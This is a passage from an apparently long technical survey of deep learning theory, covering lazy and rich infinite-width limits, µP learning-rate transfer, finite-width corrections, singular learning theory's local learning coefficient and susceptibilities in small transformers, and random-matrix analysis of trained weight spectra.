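In the coin-flip network with c = n^(−1/2), the output changes with each weight at a rate of about n^(−1/2), so training moves each weight by about n^(−1/2) too. Each movement changes the output by about 1/n. Together, the n neurons change the output enough to fit the data, but no individual neuron changes noticeably. Suppose the width is 10,000 and the four combinations of signs are equally common. For the network to output 3 when the input is 2, the weights of the neurons that respond to positive inputs only have to change in size from 1 to about 1.015 or 0.985.

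This is the lazy regime, and its serious drawback is that the network's features are still those of a random network when training ends. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that, with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its outputs evolve. An image network in this limit would not develop the edge detectors that researchers find in real ones. The formula gives an output's value and shows how it depends on the training examples, but there is no learned mechanism for an interpretability researcher to discover.

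A network can be lazy without being very wide. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. If the constant is 1,000, the output before multiplication has to change by only 0.001 to move the final output by 1. The earlier 200-neuron student with a large constant was an example. Some training of practical importance may also be nearly lazy. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished language model a little further on new data, comes close to the linear approximation.

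### How far real networks depart from the kernel

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the gap in networks trained in the ordinary way from scratch to distinguish small synthetic pictures of dogs and horses. In such tasks the test error often falls as a power of the number of training examples, and the exponent measures how quickly a method improves with more data.

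| Method | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel of the network at its random start | 0.185 | 35% |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 39% |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 51% |

The gap therefore widens with more data. It persisted across the usual range of learning rates, widths and training methods. The networks were scaled so that all three methods must agree at infinite width, so the real network's advantage comes from its finite width. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network at first reduced its error and then increased it towards that of the infinite kernel. The kernel theory requires a width much greater than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually much smaller.

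A kernel taken from a trained network does far better than one from the random start. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), a network predicts a critical temperature for each material, with an error of 2.11 kelvin on one measure. The kernel formula's error was 21.7 kelvin with the kernel from the random start and 2.24 kelvin with the kernel from the end of training. The formula can therefore come close to a real network, but only with a kernel that training has already produced, so it cannot predict the result of training in advance. Stopping training early may not give the finished kernel, because Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran found settings in which the kernel kept improving through most of training.

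Kernels with fixed features can still reproduce some behaviour that researchers tend to attribute to learned circuits, such as in-context learning, in which a language model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied a small mathematical version of this in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. Each prompt gives several noisy examples of a hidden linear rule and one further input, to which the model must apply the rule. In their main illustration, the training prompts use only 16 rules. The model with the lowest training error would therefore identify which of the 16 is most likely and fail on a new rule.

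Turnbull and Simon calculated what a kernel method learns as the number of training prompts grows. It first learns the average of the 16 training rules, then a solution that generalises to new rules, and finally it memorises the 16. Simulations with up to 50,000 prompts agreed closely with the calculation. The theory also identifies which statistics of the training rules the kernel needs to memorise them. When Turnbull and Simon removed those statistics from the data given to transformers, which learn features, unlike kernels, the transformers memorised much later. Because the kernels were generic rather than derived from a transformer, the result concerns the order in which a transformer learns, not its output on a given prompt. Turnbull and Simon accept that learning features makes the process more efficient.

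### A limit in which features move

The lazy limit comes from choosing c = n^(−1/2). With c = 1/n, the starting output is much smaller, about 0.014 on the input 2 when the width n is 10,000, and it goes to zero at infinite width. If the learning rate also grows in proportion to the width, the network is in the rich regime, where each weight moves by an amount that doesn't shrink as neurons are added.

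The coin-flip network shows the difference. Its neurons fall into four equal groups, according to the signs of a and u. The two groups with u = −1 give 0 on the training input 2, so they never change. For the other two, gradient descent gives

da/dt = 2u(3 − f)

du/dt = 2a(3 − f)

where f is the current output on 2. Neurons that start with a = u = 1 grow, and those that start with a = −1 and u = 1 shrink by the same factor. Training stops when the output reaches 3, which happens when the factor is about 2.48. The weights in the first group have then grown from 1 to 2.48, and those in the second have shrunk to 0.40 in size. As a check, (2 · 2.48² − 2 · 0.40²)/4 ≈ 3. In the lazy network the same weights changed by 1.5%. The output on −1 also differs. The two groups that respond to it cancel exactly at infinite width, so it is 0 for every seed instead of random.

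This calculation tracked only the share of neurons in each group, which theorists call a mean-field description. For general starting weights, the groups become a continuous distribution over pairs (a, u), and the output is the average of a · max(0, ux) over that distribution. All neurons follow the same equations and affect one another only through the total output, so the distribution moves like a fluid. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) was one of the papers that introduced this approach for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) explains how a whole layer reduces to one representative neuron. This neuron is driven by a random process, and averages over the population of neurons determine the statistics of that process.

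Outputs can still be calculated in the rich limit, but there is no general formula like k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. The kernel changes as the features change, so the theorist usually has to follow the whole population of neurons through training to find the final outputs.

The rich limit also resolves the apparent counterexample to the Discretization Hypothesis. In the dog and horse experiment, a moderate width beat a very large one because it let the features change during training. Infinite networks can also learn features with a different scaling, so the experiment doesn't refute the hypothesis. But a theorist who holds the hypothesis has to say which infinite network a real one approximates.

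### Scaling rules for large models

In a deep network, each layer needs its own scaling for features to keep changing during training as the width grows. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the scaling rules in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) and named them the maximal update parameterization, or µP. Under µP, the weights move as much as they can without the outputs growing without bound.

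*Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the problem with a small linear network, f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x. In the standard scheme, the u's start at about 1 and the v's at about n^(−1/2) in size. One step of gradient descent adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the error. The multiplier of x then contains the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is about θn, so the step changes the output about 100 times as much in a network 100 times wider. µP starts the v's at about 1/n and divides their learning rate by n, which reduces this term to about θ. It also multiplies the learning rate for the u's by n, so that their updates contribute about as much.

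Large models are usually trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. With Adam, the learning rate and the size of the starting weights depend on the width n as follows.

| Weights | Starting size, standard | Starting size, µP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, µP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input to first hidden layer | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
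| Between hidden layers | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | fixed | 1/n |
| Last hidden layer to output | n^(−1/2) | 1/n | fixed | 1/n |

In practice, µP lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the standard scheme, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. Under µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* also reports larger tests. In one, a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 beat the published results for that model when trained with settings tuned on a model with 40 million weights. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a nonzero value as the width grows, though only for deep linear networks.

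Recent work on language models weakens the argument that learning-rate transfer shows practical networks are close to the rich limit. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumptions behind µP hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, keeps the internal updates stable across widths. They conclude that µP acts mainly as a gentle start to training, and that engineers could largely replace it with a different schedule of learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research in which µP works mostly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay.

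Transfer also fails in some cases. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, training became unstable when a learning rate chosen under µP was carried over to large networks. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found no transfer in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weights and activity at fixed lengths, but almost perfect transfer once the scaling rules were revised. Successful transfer seems to show that the scaling is right for a given design, not that the original theory describes all of training.

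### How wide is wide enough?

A more direct test is to train the same network at many widths and see whether its behaviour stops changing. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, did this under µP. They tracked the loss, the internal features and the score that each network gave to the correct answer on individual test inputs. All of these converged as the width grew. The width required depended on the task:

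| Task | Width at which behaviour is nearly constant | Length of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small synthetic photographs (CIFAR-5m) | 128 | One pass through 5 million images |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | About 512 | Four passes |
| Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) | About 4,000 | One pass |

These widths are realistic, as the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288. But on the harder tasks, narrow networks drifted away from wide ones as training went on, so longer training requires greater width. Modern language models train on far more text than Wikitext-103, so the experiment can't show that they stay near the limit.

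Part of the drift is random and depends on the seed. Its variance is proportional to 1/width, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. The rest is systematic, since an average over many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. This supports the idea that narrowness is a kind of discretisation error. But when the networks went through the same data many times, results on the training set did not converge even at the largest widths, and wider networks were not always better.

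Theorists can also calculate the effect of finite width. The usual method starts from the infinite network and adds corrections, the largest of which is proportional to 1/width. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) organises these corrections using the diagrams that particle physicists use for such sums. The paper's first correction to the kernel's statistics matched randomly drawn networks down to a width of about 20.

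Depth makes the corrections larger. In a deep linear network with n neurons in each layer and starting weights drawn from a bell curve, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After L layers, the variance of the product is (1 + 2/n)^L − 1, or roughly 2L/n when L/n is small. With 10 layers of width 1,000, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 14% of its mean. With 100 layers of width 100, it is about 250%, and the infinite-width theory is useless. The size of the corrections therefore depends on depth divided by width, and *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) describes the same rule for nonlinear networks without shortcuts between layers. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, can depart from the theory much sooner, after a number of steps proportional to the square root of the width.

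Most modern networks avoid this build-up through residual connections, in which each layer adds a small change to its input instead of replacing it. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) shows that a deep residual network can approach its infinite limit even if each layer has only one hidden neuron. One part of the error shrinks as 1/depth and the other as 1/√(depth × hidden width), so depth can make up for small width. The limit depends on how each layer's contribution is scaled. Simon and colleagues note that the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer if the contribution is divided by the depth, and randomly if it is divided by the square root of the depth. Transformers trained under the two rules learn qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which matters more.

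*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks in which the number of examples grows in proportion to the width. Their performance can differ strongly from that of the infinite, lazy network. In plain layered networks, the correction multiplies the whole kernel by one number, to a first approximation. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, the kernel changes in a more complicated way. The paper argues that the ratio of examples to width may be a better guide to finite networks than the division into lazy and rich.

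### Transformers

Theorists have found infinitely wide transformers harder to analyze than plain networks. A transformer's attention layers let each token draw on other tokens, and the product of two learned vectors, a query and a key, determines how much. According to *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025), this product makes the limiting distribution considerably more complex, and earlier work often simplified attention so much that it lost part of what real attention can do.

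Two papers go further, but with restrictions. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) applies the Gaussian process formula to transformers, for one output token at a time and with squared error in place of the usual loss. The features in that formula stay fixed, while *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) lets them change during training. It describes training as a flow of the distribution of attention weights and gives conditions under which the flow converges. To make the mathematics work, it fixes the matrix that produces the keys and adds an extra adjustable term to the queries.

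## The geometry of the loss around trained weights

The theory of infinitely wide networks describes where training takes random initial weights. Singular learning theory instead starts with a trained network of ordinary size and describes which other weight settings would have done equally well. Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian statistics and set it out in a 2009 book. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others at the research group Timaeus now apply it to neural networks.

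In the earlier example, a neuron with input weight p and output weight q fits its data whenever pq = 0.75, so the solutions form a curve. Large networks have this freedom in many directions. A weight that contributes nothing to the output can take any value, and other weights can change as long as their effects cancel. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) works from the hypothesis that these freedoms reflect trade-offs among the parts of the network's algorithm. If so, the shape of the set of good weights contains information about that algorithm.

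### How tightly the data pin down the weights

The central quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. To define it, take the trained weights and measure the volume of nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent is easy to find when there are only one or two weights:

| Excess loss | Settings with excess loss below ε | Volume | λ |
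| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | An interval from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | An interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| (u + v)² | A strip along the line v = −u | Proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

The loss w⁴ is so flat near its minimum that the weight adds only half as much to λ as it does with w². In the last row there are two weights, but the data determine only their sum, so λ is the same as for one. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in ordinary statistical models, a network with d weights has λ = d/2, so 2λ is a kind of effective number of weights. Wang and Murfet also express λ in bits. Halving the permitted excess loss cuts the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out a setting of the weights that good.

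Sharpness misses most of this because it measures curvature only in the steepest direction. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that counting the directions with zero curvature is also inadequate, because the count doesn't distinguish a direction in which the loss grows as w⁴ from a completely flat one.

Sometimes the volume law contains an extra logarithm. For example, the loss u²v² is zero along both axes, and the volume near their crossing shrinks like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes the set of good weights a little larger.

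### When a more complex solution wins

A Bayesian learner doesn't follow a path through weight space. It starts with a broad spread of possible weights. After n examples, it gives each setting a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where L is the loss. This new distribution is called the posterior. The probability of a whole region then depends on how low the loss gets there and on how much room there is at low loss. If the loss is L₀ + w², adding up the factor e^(−nL) over all w gives e^(−nL₀) · √(π/n). The negative logarithm of this is nL₀ + ½ log n, plus a constant. Watanabe proved a general version:

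F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here F is the free energy of the region, L is the lowest loss in it, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has nearly all the probability.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 20, and a more complex one has λ = 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.001. The complex solution becomes more probable once 0.001n exceeds 30 log n, near n = 386,000. With 100,000 examples, the simple solution is more probable by a factor of about e^245, and with a million, the complex one is more probable by a factor of about e^586. Around the crossover, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it within only about 10,000 examples. If the two losses were equal, the simple solution would remain more probable for any amount of data.

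This resembles the deep linear network, whose training also alternated between plateaus and sudden improvements. Here, though, the changes happen as the amount of data grows, rather than over training time on a fixed dataset.

### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Edmund Lau and co-workers estimate λ from an average. They give each setting of the weights near the trained ones a probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is now the excess loss and t is a large number. By the volume law, the sum of e^(−tL) over these settings is proportional to t^(−λ). The average excess loss is minus the derivative of the sum's logarithm with respect to t, which is λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives λ. For the loss w², this gives exactly 1/2.

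To draw samples from this distribution, researchers restart gradient descent from the trained weights and add random noise to every step. They also add a pull towards the starting point, which grows with distance, to keep the sampler from moving to a different solution. The more ways the weights can change without raising the loss much, the more often the samples have low loss, and the lower the estimate.

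The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the loss has curvature μ in some direction and the spring has strength γ, that direction adds ½ · tμ/(tμ + γ) to the estimate instead of ½. A direction with tμ = γ adds only 1/4. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached, but Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training as long as the spring is strong enough.

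### Stages of training in small transformers

Developmental interpretability is the study of how internal structure forms during training. In one of its main experiments, Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with 3 million weights and two attention layers, each with eight attention heads. They estimated the LLC throughout training and marked the start of a new stage wherever its curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal workings.

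| Training steps | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |

Induction heads let a model continue repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "the" and copies the token that followed it. Induction heads rely on first-layer heads that attend to the previous token, and together these heads form the induction circuit. The LLC also marked a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

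Their second transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer linear rules from examples in its prompt. Its training stages also matched changes in its behaviour, and similar stages appeared with other seeds. In both models, the LLC fell during part of training. In the second, it fell while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on those with unusually large inputs.

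These results show that the LLC can detect a change before anyone knows what to look for. But it took other measurements to identify what had changed, and the experiment doesn't establish that the geometry caused the change. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian learning as an analogy and note that no existing theory of network development fully explains the falling LLC. Like sharpness, the LLC is a single number for the whole data set.

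### Susceptibilities

To connect parts of a network with particular data, Murfet and his co-workers borrow another technique from physics. A physicist can learn about the inside of a magnet by applying a weak field and measuring the response. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain the idea with the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1) and tend to align with their neighbours. A field of strength h on one spin s changes the average total spin M of a region at the rate

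d⟨M⟩/dh = β · Cov(M, s)

where the angle brackets denote an average over thermal fluctuations and β is the inverse temperature. The field enters the probability of each arrangement as a factor e^(βhs), and differentiating this factor produces the covariance. The right-hand side can be measured with no field at all, because the spin's random fluctuations already show which other spins move with it.

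Elliott and Murfet simulated a 20 × 20 grid of spins divided down the middle by a wall with a single gap. At moderate temperatures, the covariance of a spin in the left half with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the right half, so one could detect the wall from the covariances alone. Near the critical temperature, where β is about 0.44, correlations spread through the gap and the ratio fell towards 1. At high temperatures, both covariances were small. The method therefore works only at temperatures that suit the structure.

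In a second grid, a wall separated two regions that both bordered a third. A spin's covariance with the total of its own region was between 25 and 41, compared with at most about 1 for the region across the wall.

The same mathematics applies to networks, with weights in place of spins and loss in place of energy. A small change in the training data takes the place of the field. The susceptibility of a component C, such as an attention head, to a training example z is

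χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the excess loss when only the weights in C move, ℓ is the loss on z, and L is the average loss. The covariance is over noisy samples near the trained weights, and χ measures how the freedom of C would change if z became slightly more common. Once the component's average is subtracted, a negative value suggests that C helps predict z, since changes to C that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on z too. A positive value suggests that C hinders that prediction. Replacing φ with the loss on another example gives the Bayesian influence function, which helps trace outputs to training data.

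### Heads and tokens in language models

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of the same 3-million-weight model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections. It then looked for the combinations of heads and tokens that accounted for most of the variation. One pattern, common to all the heads, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. This pattern mostly separated the starts of words from their ends.

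The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other 11 and linked them to repeated text. Baker and colleagues found this division with all four seeds they tried. Researchers had already found the circuit by other means, so the result is a successful check on the method rather than a new discovery. A third pattern corresponded less clearly to heads that match brackets.

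The method found much more in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million weights. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed each component's susceptibility for each of 780,000 tokens in context, and identified 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities across the components. An asterisk falls into different clusters depending on whether it means multiplication or marks text as italic. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Most clusters in a random sample of 30 had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

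Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for breaking up a network's internal activity into interpretable pieces. They found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%), though the autoencoders came from a larger model with 70 million weights. The clusters were still recognisable when the team recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. When they searched those larger models afresh, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, and they suggest that noisier sampling may be one reason.

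These lists are the closest singular learning theory comes to describing a single prediction. Each list shows which parts of the network are sensitive to one token in one context, but not the steps of the computation. It also describes many slightly altered copies of the network, whereas the prediction comes from one exact set of weights.

### Choosing data to produce a wanted structure

If small changes in the data produce proportional changes inside the network, one can work backwards from a desired change to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They first tried it on the induction circuit, using susceptibilities to find tokens linked to the circuit. They then trained new models with these tokens given zero, normal, double or quadruple weight. Zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while extra weight made them form sooner. Normal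 training usually produced one induction head, and quadruple weight often produced three. Many of these tokens continue repeated phrases, so one might have expected these results without the theory.

In the second, more demanding experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks whether the numbers are equal. Earlier work had shown that which rule a transformer learns depends on the random seed.

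Both rules have the same training loss, so the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. "Almost nested" strings, which would be correct without an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, should count against the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings, which also have one pair too many but spend more of their length with closing parentheses in the lead, should count against the counting rule. Both rules reject all these strings, so the additions don't directly teach the network which rule to use. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on the kind of string left out of training:

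| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted kind of string |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost equal strings | 0.497 |

The score on this test is close to 1 for a network that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that counts. With the almost nested strings, all 100 models learned to count, as predicted. Outputs that had depended on the seed, such as the one for "))((", became nearly the same in every run.

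The almost equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule. They shifted the results in the intended direction, but did so by lowering the LLC of both rules, with a larger drop for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The method picked useful data in both cases, but the theory correctly explained only one.

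### A test on a billion-weight model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether the components that matter most to a computation also have the most tightly constrained weights. They studied Pythia-1B on strings of nested brackets, where the model must predict the next closing bracket. They first identified the mechanism through experiments on the network, without using geometry, and assigned 26 of the model's 144 components to a circuit that keeps track of open brackets. Removing the part of these components' output that encodes the open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size hardly changed it.

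At each of 154 checkpoints saved during training, Ji and colleagues measured every component's average curvature, which shows how much small changes in its weights alter the model's predictions. They also measured how much the predictions change when the component is removed. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints tended to go together. After controlling for the loss, the scale of the weights and the stage of training, the median partial rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would be none.

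Much of this agreement came from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's curvature with the median effect of removal across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they paired it with the effect of removing a random other component, the correlation was 0.26. For 82% of the components, curvature matched the component's own removal effect better than it matched these substitutes. Curvature therefore carries some information about the specific component, but much less than the correlation of 0.51 suggests.

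An estimate that counts constrained directions, and so comes closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. Its correlation was 0.40 with the component's own effect and 0.13 with the model-wide median. But among the 26 circuit components, its correlation with their own effects was only 0.09. A component can become more important while the number of constrained directions stays the same. For example, if an output is s times a weight, λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but removing the weight has a larger effect as s grows.

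At the end of training, ranking the components by an LLC estimate gave similar results to ranking them by the effect of removing each one, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in ordinary text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.

They also found a serious fault in the usual sampler, which is supposed to explore the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights. With the standard settings, it typically moved weights by about three to seven times their usual size, and no run ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. The resulting estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 test cases, although a true LLC cannot be negative. With a spring strong enough to keep the sampler nearby, the spring determined the samples almost by itself, so they carried hardly any information about the loss.

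Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only samples inside the region. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic. In one check, everything beyond ordinary curvature made up 0.032% of the estimate. This weakens the case for singular learning theory at this scale, because the theory's main advantage over ordinary curvature is handling losses such as w⁴. The study covers one model and one artificial task, and doesn't show that the sampler also fails in the much smaller models where researchers found the training stages and the induction circuit.

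### Does the theory explain generalisation?

A summary of a talk by Hoogland says that singular learning theory uses the freedom in networks' weights to explain why they generalise. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) disputes this with the example of a learner that fits polynomials using 15 weights. One weight is the constant term, the product of two others is the coefficient of x, the product of three more is the coefficient of x², and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The theory applies fully to this learner, but each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether it has to equal zero or not. A complicated quartic and the zero function therefore have the same λ, 5/2.

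The extra logarithms in the volume law slightly favour zero coefficients, most strongly for x⁴, since any of five weights can make that coefficient vanish. If the designer used five weights for the constant and one for x⁴, this preference would reverse. The learner's bias thus comes from the way its weights map to functions. Skalse argues that an explanation of generalisation must show why this map favours the right functions in real networks, and that the theory does little to explain this.

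One defender of the theory replied that the polynomial example is unusual, and that in practice functions with a low λ probably have short descriptions. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, acknowledged a gap between what most people want to know and what the theory currently provides. But he argued that singular learning theory can include the study of the map from weights to functions. Skalse's objection seems right about explaining generalisation, but it is weaker against the experiments on training stages and token clusters, which only require the geometry to reflect what the network has learned.

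Another difficulty is that the free-energy formula becomes exact only as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that its errors at finite n could be enormous in a network with many weights. The problem can appear even with one weight. For the loss w⁴ + 0.01w², λ is 1/2 because the second term dominates near zero, but only when w is smaller than 0.1 in size, where the loss is below 0.0002. With a hundred examples, a Bayesian learner can't detect such small differences, and the volume behaves as if λ were about 1/4. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found curvatures of every size with no gap between them, so their count of constrained directions kept growing as they raised t, without settling on one value.

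Engineers train networks by gradient descent, while the theory describes Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet say the link between the two has some theoretical and experimental support but is still a hypothesis. In one such experiment, which Hoogland and colleagues cite, small networks switched suddenly between solutions under both kinds of learning, and the estimated LLC jumped at the same time.

Gradient descent and Bayesian learning can also give different results. In the example with pq = 0.75, gradient descent with small steps ends at a single point on the curve, determined by the starting weights, while a Bayesian learner spreads its probability along the curve. This difference can affect individual outputs, as in the parentheses experiment. With plenty of data, the free-energy formula assigns almost all the probability to one rule unless the two LLCs are nearly equal. Yet when Wang and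 Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data, most learned to count and others learned to check the nesting, so retraining could still reverse a network's classification of "))((".

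## Patterns in the trained weight matrices

Estimating the LLC takes data, because the LLC depends on how the loss changes around the trained weights. Other researchers look only at the trained weights themselves. They think training leaves recognisable traces in the weight matrices, so someone without the training data can still judge how well a network has learned. This would be useful because companies often publish a model's weights but not its data.

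*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) gives good reason to think that training leaves traces in the weights. In a collection of 120,000 image networks, simple statistics of the weights could rank the networks by accuracy, with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But such a predictor doesn't explain what a well-trained matrix looks like or why. Random matrix theory is a more principled approach. It describes what the weights would look like if training had left no trace, and researchers look for departures from that.

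### What random weights look like

Take a layer of 4,000 neurons that reads 1,000 inputs. Its weight matrix W has N = 4,000 rows and M = 1,000 columns. The layer's correlation matrix is

X = (1/N) WᵀW

The eigenvectors of X are 1,000 perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. The eigenvalue λ of each one is the average squared response of the layer's neurons to an input of length 1 along that direction.

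Before training, the weights are independent random numbers. Suppose they have mean 0 and variance σ² = 1. For any direction fixed in advance, the average squared response is then close to 1, but some of the 1,000 eigenvectors get a stronger response by luck. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the limits of this luck. As *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix lie between

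λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)²

where c = M/N is the aspect ratio. Here c is 0.25, so the limits are (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. An eigenvalue clearly above 2.25 is a sign of learned structure. The limits are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, put the random variation of the largest eigenvalue at around M^(−2/3), which is only 0.01 for this layer.

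A pattern learned in training can be too weak to show up in the eigenvalue spectrum. Suppose training strengthens one direction so that, without the random variation, its eigenvalue would be 1 + θ. If θ is greater than √c, the matrix has an outlier at (1 + θ)(1 + c/θ). With c = 0.25, a pattern of strength θ = 1 produces an eigenvalue of 2.5, just above the random range, which ends at 2.25. A pattern with θ of 0.5 or less produces no outlier. A spectrum that looks random is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) likewise argues against looking only at the largest singular values in transformers.

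Recent studies apply the law to language models. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the random variance from the median eigenvalue of each attention matrix and treats all eigenvalues above λ₊ as signal. According to the paper, this threshold is only approximate because trained weights are not independent random numbers. *Diffract* (2026) studies models adapted to new subject areas and sets the scale by comparing each matrix with a randomised version of itself.

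An outlier shows that a layer responds strongly to inputs along one direction, but not what that direction means or whether a particular input has any component along it.

### The heavy-tail exponent

In many well-trained networks, the eigenvalues thin out gradually up to a few very large ones, with no neat division between a random bulk and a few outliers. Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, take this heavy tail as a sign of good training. Their *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a series of phases in which the spectrum is first random, then has outliers, and finally becomes heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed phase, no particular eigenvalue size separates signal from noise.

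They model the tail as a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues falls as λ^(−α) above a starting value λ_min. With α = 2, one tail eigenvalue in ten is more than ten times λ_min. With α = 4, only one in a thousand is. To fit α to n tail eigenvalues, they use the maximum likelihood formula

α = 1 + n / [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λₙ/λ_min)]

For a toy tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8 that starts at 1, this gives 1 + 4/ln 64 ≈ 1.96. If the tail starts at 2 instead, the same data give 1 + 3/ln 8 ≈ 2.44. Because the estimate depends on the starting value, the software tries many and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data.

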